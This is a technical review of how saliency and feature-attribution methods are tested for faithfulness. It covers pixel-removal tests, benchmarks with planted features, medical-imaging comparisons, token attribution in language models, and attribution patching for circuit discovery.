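This test is also biased, in this case towards ranking by absolute gradient. In a linear model, an adversarial step moves every feature by the same amount, so each feature lowers the output in proportion to its absolute gradient, and no other ranking can do better. For the earlier model 2a + b, with a at 0.1 and b at 0.9, the adversarial test puts a first, whereas blacking out the pixels puts b first. The winners in the first column are consistent with this bias, since all of them use gradients at or near the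 input and none uses integrated gradients. AIM is a reasonable test of which features the model is sensitive to, but a poor test of which features account for the output compared with a baseline.

### Do the measures agree with one another?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) tested saliency metrics with methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, using one network and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They scored each map by removing up to 100 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and by correlating pixel scores with the effect of removing single pixels.

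The rankings varied widely from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it was that high only because the edge detector consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37, and the correlation test got at most 0.09. An average over thousands of images may still show which method is better overall, but it is little help in deciding which map to trust for one photograph.

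Changing the order of removal reversed the average ranking of the methods. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best when the lowest-ranked were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over these with the average colour removes little. Painting over an edge only changes its contrast.

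Scores from the two orders were positively correlated across images, at 0.11 to 0.77 depending on the method. The two tests therefore tended to disagree, since a large fall in output is good in one and bad in the other. The correlation probably arises because the network loses confidence in some images quickly, whichever pixels are removed.

Tomsett and colleagues first built images from simple rules so that they would know the correct maps and could compare the measures with them. The models this required were too simple for their results to predict what happened with realistic ones.

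### The breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. The model was only 57% accurate on the 116 test scans, but a faithful map should reflect a mediocre model just as well as a good one.

Transformers divide an image into patches and use attention weights to combine information from them, so blocking attention to a patch removes it without putting any colour in its place. The table compares deletion scores for this method and three replacement values. Lower scores are better.

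| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The black and white values were far outside the range of real scans. With black, even random removal quickly ruined the prediction, so a good map could do almost no better. With attention blocked, the best maps clearly did better than random. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, went from slightly worse than random to much better. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, were the top two under every replacement, but their order depended on the replacement and on whether the test covered all the patches or only the first 30%.

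Whether a map was specific to the class being tested mattered more. Some attention maps are the same for every class, while a deletion test tracks the output for one class. To make the comparison fair, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each of the other methods' maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind every other method except random. Much of its lead had come from using a map made for the class being tested.

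Poolpol and colleagues note that patch size and the choice between the predicted and the true class can also affect a result, but they didn't vary either. The comparison of random pixels with random blocks suggests that patch size can matter a great deal. The choice of class may matter less, judging by a larger comparison on ImageNet.

### Training a method on its own test

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Learn to Rank*. They trained a network to produce maps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels is an all-or-nothing operation with no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can be partly removed. The maps explain a separate image classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

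A network trained on the deletion score could learn to attack the classifier by selecting pixels that lower the output when blacked out only because the altered image causes an error. Schinagl and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing whole regions from a grid that changed in size and position, and by penalising isolated bright pixels.

The table includes two other methods, MDA and TIS. MDA searches for the best order separately for each image, using the same kind of score. TIS removes groups of patches and records the effect, but doesn't optimise the score. Average drop instead measures the percentage fall in confidence after darkening each part of the photograph according to its attribution, so lower is better.

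| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 |
| Trained network | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 |

MDA beat integrated gradients on the two scores it was designed for, but its average drop, where lower is better, was more than twice as large. Average drop isn't a neutral measure either, because a map that gives every pixel the highest score leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect zero. The trained network did better on average drop, but TIS matched or beat that network on two of the three measures without being trained on any of them.

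The trained network's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, which Schinagl and colleagues present as an advantage. But the network contains DINOv3, a large vision model that can pick out objects without using the classifier, so a sharp outline could come from DINOv3 and not reflect what the classifier used. Once a method has trained on deletion and insertion, those scores can't show that it is faithful, and it needs a different test.

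When Schinagl and colleagues explained the true class instead of the predicted one, all nine methods kept the same order on deletion.

### Which rankings hold across tests?

Very few removal tests show which attributions are faithful, and different tests have ranked the same methods differently. In ROAR, the plain gradient beat integrated gradients on all three datasets at 90% removal, but in tests by Cai and colleagues, integrated gradients came out ahead on all five networks. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad won under ROAR by a wide margin, but when Rong and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, ordinary integrated gradients beat its squared and variance-based versions. Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have disagreed about which method is most faithful.

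Grad-CAM's results depend heavily on the network. It did well under ROAR on convolutional networks in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and was near the top on the breast scans, but on ViT-B/16 it had the worst deletion score of nine methods. A method can also do well without responding much to the class, as guided backpropagation did when it beat integrated gradients in the blurring test by Binder and colleagues.

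The best-supported ranking only compares versions of integrated gradients, which usually improves when averaged over noisy inputs or several baselines. The noisy-input version ranked first in both removal orders in the ROAD experiments and on both ImageNet networks in tests by Cai and colleagues. Kavak and Wachinger found a similar gain from averaging over noise baselines. The exception is ROAR, where smoothing made integrated gradients worse on Birdsnap and Food-101. Some of the gain in the other tests may come from the bias towards smoother maps.

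A removal test is more convincing for checking a single map than for ranking attribution methods. If hiding the highlighted area lowers the model's output much more than hiding random areas of the same size and shape, and this holds for several ways of filling in the hidden area, the output depends on that area.

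## Which methods find the right features when the answer is known?

A tester can set the right answer in advance by building a dataset in which only certain features lead to the right label. The tester then trains a model on it, confirms that the model uses those features, and checks whether the attributions point to them. BlockMNIST, with its digits and meaningless patches, was a small test of this kind. Removal tests are instead used to infer from a model's outputs which features it used, and they need a replacement colour for each removed pixel. Tests with a known answer avoid this because the tester explains unaltered examples from the dataset.

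### Making a model use a planted feature

A model may use other features even when a planted one predicts the label perfectly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of empty skies and forests correctly, so it had learned the backgrounds. They treated a map that highlights only the background as ideal. Integrated gradients matched this ideal fairly well, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, and the plain gradient scored 0.62. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which clearly did best when ROAR removed pixels, scored below 0.08.

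But *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that a network trained on the same data could also be highly accurate on the animals alone, so a map that highlights the bird might be right.

One experiment made the original features useless by randomly assigning labels to photographs of two similar bird species. The researchers then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the watermark would get about half the answers right, so one that gets more than 95% right must be using it.

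They also count every place where an alteration could have been. Suppose images in one class have a watermark at the top and images in the other have it at the bottom. A network can tell the classes apart using only the top edge, because an empty top edge indicates the second class. A high score on that empty edge is then correct, but a test that accepts only the visible watermark would count it as a mistake.

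Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, so the tester only needs to know in which of the two a feature matters more. They found that some methods were more likely than others to produce false positives.

### Altered bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For each of the 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate, they measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the area where the alteration could appear. They expected this share to be close to 100%.

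SHAP did best, averaging 69%, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. A random map would have scored 40%, because the area covered that much of the image on average. No method was consistently close to 100%. The methods often found a watermark more easily when its presence decided the label than when its absence did. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help with the faint ones.

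A share below 100% is not always an error. To tell whether the hue of a patch has shifted, a network might compare the patch with its surroundings. The surroundings would then be suppressor variables, and a method that gives them a score would be right about the model. This explanation is less convincing for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

In another experiment, they kept some of the original labels, so that the bird itself was informative again. If 70% of the labels are original, the bird alone allows 70% accuracy. Adding the watermark raises accuracy from 50% to 100% without the bird, and from 70% to 100% with it. The watermark's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 40 points, which is 80% of the 50-point total. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as it should when the bird became more informative, but its share for the other alterations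 did not, even though SHAP is designed to estimate Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which determine how much a text network draws on each word. They changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" if the review had one label and "a" if it had the other. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over eleven training runs.

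### One object or several

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested whether maps can also recover rules that combine several cues, not just a single cue such as a watermark. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box.

The labels follow one of seven rules. Two each depend on a single object, such as "yes if the large box is present". The other five combine objects. In one of them, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. Kim and colleagues checked that the network was right on new images with every combination of objects. By comparing combinations that differ in one object, they confirmed which objects affected the prediction.

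A map counts as successful if more than half of its total attribution falls on the objects that matter. The table shows the averages.

| Methods | One object decides | Objects interact |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above half, with the best results | Just above half |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | Above half | A larger drop |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Below half | Below half |

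The averages hide many failures. One version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination of objects for both simple rules. For the complex rules, only one version of LRP did so, and only on one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every visible object whatever the rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

The black background probably helps some of these methods. With a black baseline, integrated gradients puts all its attribution on the white objects, so if only one object is visible, the method gets a perfect share for any network. The plain gradient, by contrast, can give scores to empty places where adding an object would change the output, as it did on BlockMNIST.

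Other results fit this explanation. All methods did worse as more objects appeared, even when the rule stayed the same. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below half, even for simple rules. Adversarial training improved the gradient and SmoothGrad on simple rules, in line with what Shah and colleagues had found, but every method still did worse on complex ones.

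### Questions, bird parts and hidden patterns

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects, and a question might ask for the colour of the small cube. Another question about the same scene can make a different object relevant, so a map that outlines every object will score badly. The objects are also placed at random, whereas in ordinary photographs a map can score well just by highlighting the centre.

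The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones, which can involve counting or comparing objects. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on it, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons. The right answer is a little less certain than in SMERF. A network has to tell the small cube from the other objects, so some of the attribution may correctly fall on those objects. The benchmark's measures partly allow for this, because they are based only on the assumption that most of the attribution belongs on the target.

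*FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Because a computer draws the birds, a tester can remove the wings without leaving a grey patch and see how the model's output changes. The benchmark scores explanations by part instead of by pixel, on the assumption that people think in concepts.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) reports the most negative results, using one linear and three non-linear image tasks. Across three types of network, popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors. They also gave high scores to features with no statistical relationship to the target. Some of those scores may be correct about the model, since Clark and colleagues count high scores for suppressor variables as errors, even though a model can use these variables to cancel noise in other features.

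These benchmarks all date from before 2025, and later work has mostly used them to develop new methods. In 2025, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* used XAI-TRIS to compare LIME with PatternLocal, a method intended to give less credit to unrelated features, at different levels of contrast between the true pattern and the noise. The researchers tuned the methods' settings to bring the maps as close as possible to the known answer. Nobody can do this for a real image, so the results may be better than a user would get.

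### Looking for a shortcut

People often use saliency maps to check whether a network relies on an unintended shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

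They then checked what each network had learned by adding the signal to images the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class, they counted the network as relying on the signal. They called a network normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals and every class.

The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag. All the images contain the tag.

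| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

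The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag better for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The 2026 experiment with watermarked cats and dogs had much the same result. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no obvious shape for a map to outline.

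Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a user who does not know about the tag and sees only images without it, so the maps have no tag to highlight. They compared the maps from the two kinds of network and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. For the hand X-rays, the SSIM between the two sets of maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. By their guideline this is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But maps can differ just as much between two networks without a planted shortcut, and a user with only one network cannot make this comparison.

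A real user might happen to find tagged images while looking through the training data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. A person may still miss a difference that the score detects.

The maps worked best when users already suspected the tag, but those users can run a simpler test by pasting the tag onto other images and seeing whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish what their networks relied on.

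### What people concluded from the maps

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw images of dogs, the network's predictions, and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
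|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table gives median ratings. Most testers noticed that the maps for the second network did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Testers rejected the third network more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The maps would have helped little there, because the map for a training image with a wrong label looked much like the one from a network trained with the right label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely more on maps in a task where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

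The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Without any explanation of the network's predictions, the median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 4 in both the warned and unwarned groups. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network.

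Only the participants who had received the warning and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user chooses. People can ignore or misread a correct map, so these ratings measure how useful the maps were, not how faithful.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' marks

Many benchmarks instead judge maps by whether they agree with people. *Saliency-Bench*, for example, evaluates how well maps align with human reasoning. Zhou and colleagues object that such agreement is evidence only that a map is plausible, because a network can reach the same answer as a person from different cues.

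Medical studies usually compare saliency maps with areas that radiologists have marked. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia. They rated each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked pixel scores higher than every unmarked one.

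| What they compared with the marks | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad's averaging | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best method, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marks on other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is for one fixed picture that contains no information about the patient, and only XRAI did significantly better than it. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over whole segments of an image, which probably helps it match solid areas. But it failed the test in which Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights, because its maps changed too little.

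The study also tested how well maps from a network with random weights located the disease. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and the averaged version of integrated gradients did better on the random network than on the trained one, and ordinary integrated gradients did about equally well on both. So any success these maps had at locating pneumonia did not come from what the network had learned.

Retraining the same type of network also changed the maps. For a collapsed lung, the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps from two separately trained copies ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. Both maps may be correct if the copies use different parts of the image, but the difference between them makes a single map a poor guide to where the disease is.

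A map can score badly against the marks because the network used something outside the marked area, or because the map misrepresents what the network used. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A map that highlights the tube will score badly, even though it has found a shortcut that a hospital needs to know about. A map will also score badly if the network uses the lung but the map highlights something else. We can't tell from the marks which has happened. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's also can't trace a small or irregular area, even if the network responded to it.

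The marks do show whether a doctor can use the map to find the disease. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to find the disease instead, and their figures support that recommendation.

### Are planted features too simple?

Real networks probably combine many faint cues, so a test with white boxes or hospital tags may show little about how a method would do on a tumour. *AttributionLab* (2023), another synthetic benchmark, acknowledges that its settings "may appear primitive" but presents them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before anyone relies on them. Kim and colleagues treat their results as a rough upper limit on a method's performance in practice, because scores fell when they made the rules more complex or the backgrounds more natural.

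This is a good reason not to read much into a success. Finding one white box on a black background is little evidence that integrated gradients will find a tumour. Failures are harder to interpret. A method could fail these tests and still do better on ordinary photographs, because planting a feature can create difficulties that ordinary data lack. When objects appear in random places, for instance, the gradient can give scores to many places that are empty. Zhou and colleagues also had to make the bird itself uninformative, which left the network with only one cue, sometimes a very subtle one.

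Zhou and colleagues suggest a "dry run" on a model guaranteed to use a known feature before explaining the real model. A hospital worried that its network relies on tags in its scans could plant tags in some scans and train two networks, one that has to use the tags and one that has no reason to. If the maps highlight the tags equally in both, or in neither, they won't help the hospital tell whether its real network relies on tags.

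## Do these methods work on language models and inside networks?

Gradients measure the effect of small changes, but a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't change by a small amount. Researchers therefore compute gradients for text using each token's embedding. An embedding can contain thousands of numbers, each with its own gradient, so the user has to combine these gradients into one score. Different ways of combining them can disagree about whether a token matters. For example, if a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1), the length of the gradient is about 1.12, but gradient times input gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.

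Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, such as the zero or masked embeddings in *GrAInS* (2025). The straight line from the baseline to the input still passes through points that match no word.

The user also has to choose which output to explain, because a language model computes new logits for every token it generates. One choice is the logit of a single token, such as "Canberra" in an answer about Australia's capital. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead holds a whole response fixed and scores the tokens of the prompt. This can miss the influence of earlier tokens in the response on later ones. If a model works out 17 + 25 by first writing "7 + 5 = 12", the final digits may depend more on that step than on the question.

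*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tracks such steps by attributing each generated token to all the tokens before it. A 200-token prompt with a 300-token answer produces more than 100,000 scores, which the paper averages by sentence.

### Gradients and removal on large language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two that require free-text output. The evaluation randomly sets some token embeddings to zero, and each token's attribution determines its chance of being kept.

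In an earlier version of this test, methods with higher average scores kept more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then beat integrated gradients on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089. Huang and Chan fixed this by raising each method's scores to a power, so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, taking the square roots of 0.25 and 0.81 gives 0.5 and 0.9, which raises the average from 0.53 to 0.7.

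The table averages the results over both models and all five datasets. Higher is better for both measures. Value Zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time, and ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from another language model.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.396 | 0.639 |
| Gradient | 0.484 | 0.684 |
| Gradient times input | 0.486 | 0.686 |
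| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.682 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.479 | 0.641 |
| ReAGent | 0.439 | 0.632 |

The three gradient methods performed almost equally on this test, and extra computation did not improve the results. On Llama, the plain gradient took 0.63 seconds per example, integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45, ReAGent took 17.5 and Value Zeroing took 45.2.

The comprehensiveness column also overstates the advantage over random scores, because one dataset of yes-or-no questions dominates the average. Integrated gradients beat random scores on sufficiency in all ten combinations of model and dataset, but in only five on comprehensiveness. Even on sufficiency, the methods beat random scores only when the model kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words wrongly or the model needed more context.

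Integrated gradients did better in other comparisons. *GrAInS* found it more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad for choosing influential tokens. In *DMDIntel* (2026), masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest greatly reduced accuracy at detecting hate speech, but the method often picked out only a few toxic keywords and missed words that mattered in context. Those keywords may still be a faithful explanation, since a classifier could rely on them alone.

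### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

Attribution can also score parts inside a network. A transformer's main parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The numbers a part outputs for a given input are its activation. Activation patching measures a part's effect directly:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". Record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
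2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which "Sally" replaces the second "John".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give one part its activation from the corrupted run. The change in the logit difference is the part's effect.

Researchers can do the same for a connection between two parts. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

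estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the clean activation, a′ is the corrupted one, and M is the logit difference. This is a first-order estimate because it assumes the gradient is constant from a to a′. The calculation is the same as gradient times input, but with the corrupted run as the baseline.

Saturation therefore causes the same error as before. Suppose M = min(a, 1), where a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching lowers M by 1, but the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

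*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) takes the remedy from integrated gradients. Its method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), runs the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted embeddings and averages the gradients. With five steps, the values of a in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, compared with a true effect of −1.

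Blending also lets users measure how far the whole output distribution moves from its original state. Ordinary attribution patching would score every connection zero on this measure, because the distance is at its minimum of zero at the clean prompt, so its gradient there is also zero.

### From scores to circuits

A circuit is a set of connections that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits by giving every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. A score of 1 means the circuit behaves like the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

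One study compared circuits found by ordinary attribution patching and by EAP-IG with circuits from exact patching, on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. For subject–verb agreement, the circuit from ordinary attribution patching was completely unfaithful until it included 1,000 connections. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to one essential connection near the input. On the task with Mary and John, however, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

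EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on every task. They also more closely matched exact patching on the top 50 or so connections, which circuits mostly depend on. However, EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the size of each effect more accurately.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested these methods on four models and four kinds of task: the names task above, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science. They built circuits of many sizes and averaged how far each circuit's result was from 1, so lower scores are better. The table shows five of the eleven combinations of task and model.

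| Task and model | Random circuit | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | too slow |
| Harder science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | too slow |

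Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average, though across all eleven combinations it beat ordinary attribution patching in only four, tied in four and lost in three. Its clearest advantage is on the benchmark's other score, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that EAP-IG won all eleven comparisons on that score on hidden test questions. But one of its scores was 3.20, and a score of 1 would match the full model. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out parts that oppose the right answer, so a high score doesn't mean the circuit is faithful.

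Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because the method is slow, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. If two parts of a network do the same job, exact patching can score both at zero, just as blacking out one pixel at a time missed both pixels in min(a + b, 1).

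The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. Attribution patching ranked a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it 73% of the time, and EAP-IG did so 71% of the time. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of input embeddings reached 81%, but the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

Three teams improved on these results in the 2025 shared task. One averaged the scores from several versions of attribution patching and another method, which raised the score for favouring the right answer from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 on the names task. Another dropped connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the data. This improved results slightly on some tasks but made them much worse on multiple choice in Llama, where the distance from the full model rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

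EAP-IG was still the recommended default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit from July 2026.

### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors for individual parts of a model. In GPT-2 Small, exact patching ranked one attention head that detects repeated names 7th, while attribution patching ranked it 27th and estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true size.

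One proposed correction adds a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. In the example with M = min(a, 1), a single correction at a = 2 would not help, because the curvature there is also zero. A version that takes several steps, as integrated gradients does, covers more of the line. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

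| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | too slow | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | too slow | 48.7 |

These integrated gradients follow each head's own activation from its clean to its corrupted value, which would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama. EAP-IG takes much less compute because it scores all the parts together.

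By completeness, integrating the gradient along one head's line should reproduce the exact effect of patching that head, given enough steps. But on Pythia's names task, going from 10 steps to about 40 did not reduce the remaining error. Something other than a changing gradient probably contributes to this error, and Zhang and Wang's theory doesn't explain what.

The five-step correction beat both attribution patching and EAP-IG on both benchmark scores in five of the six combinations Zhang and Wang tested. However, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that more accurate scores for single parts don't guarantee a faithful circuit. The largest model they tested has 9 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the results carry over to the much larger models now in use.

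### Attributions to sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers call these numbers features, although they come from inside the model rather than its input.

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked attributions to such features by changing the features themselves. They used film reviews and one layer of GPT-2 Small:

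1. They trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from the features whether a review is positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network.
2. They attributed each probe's output to its features and averaged the attributions over 2,000 sentences.
3. They raised each of 116 features in turn and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

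The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured changes. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP and integrated gradients (identical) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
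| Neural probe: integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

The attributions correlated modestly with how much a feature affected the output, but they did not reliably predict whether it raised or lowered the output. These correlations were also fragile, as none remained significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features.

The attributions may still be accurate despite these weak results, because they explain the probe and the test measures GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that predicts sentiment even if GPT-2 barely uses it. When Zhang and Wang instead used attribution patching to explain GPT-2's own output on the names task, the scores for about 2,500 features in each of two layers had a correlation above 0.999 with the scores from exact patching.

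Averaging attributions over sentences probably explains much of their failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, each attribution is a weight times the feature's change from the baseline, which was the average of 100 training sentences. Over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset, the average change is close to zero and its sign is mostly random. Multiplying the weight by this change makes the sign of the average attribution mostly random too, even though the weights alone did predict direction. Attributions for single sentences did somewhat better, with average correlations for direction of 0.144 and 0.094 among active features.

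The researchers also edited sentences to change their sentiment in a known way. After they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", the attributions ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

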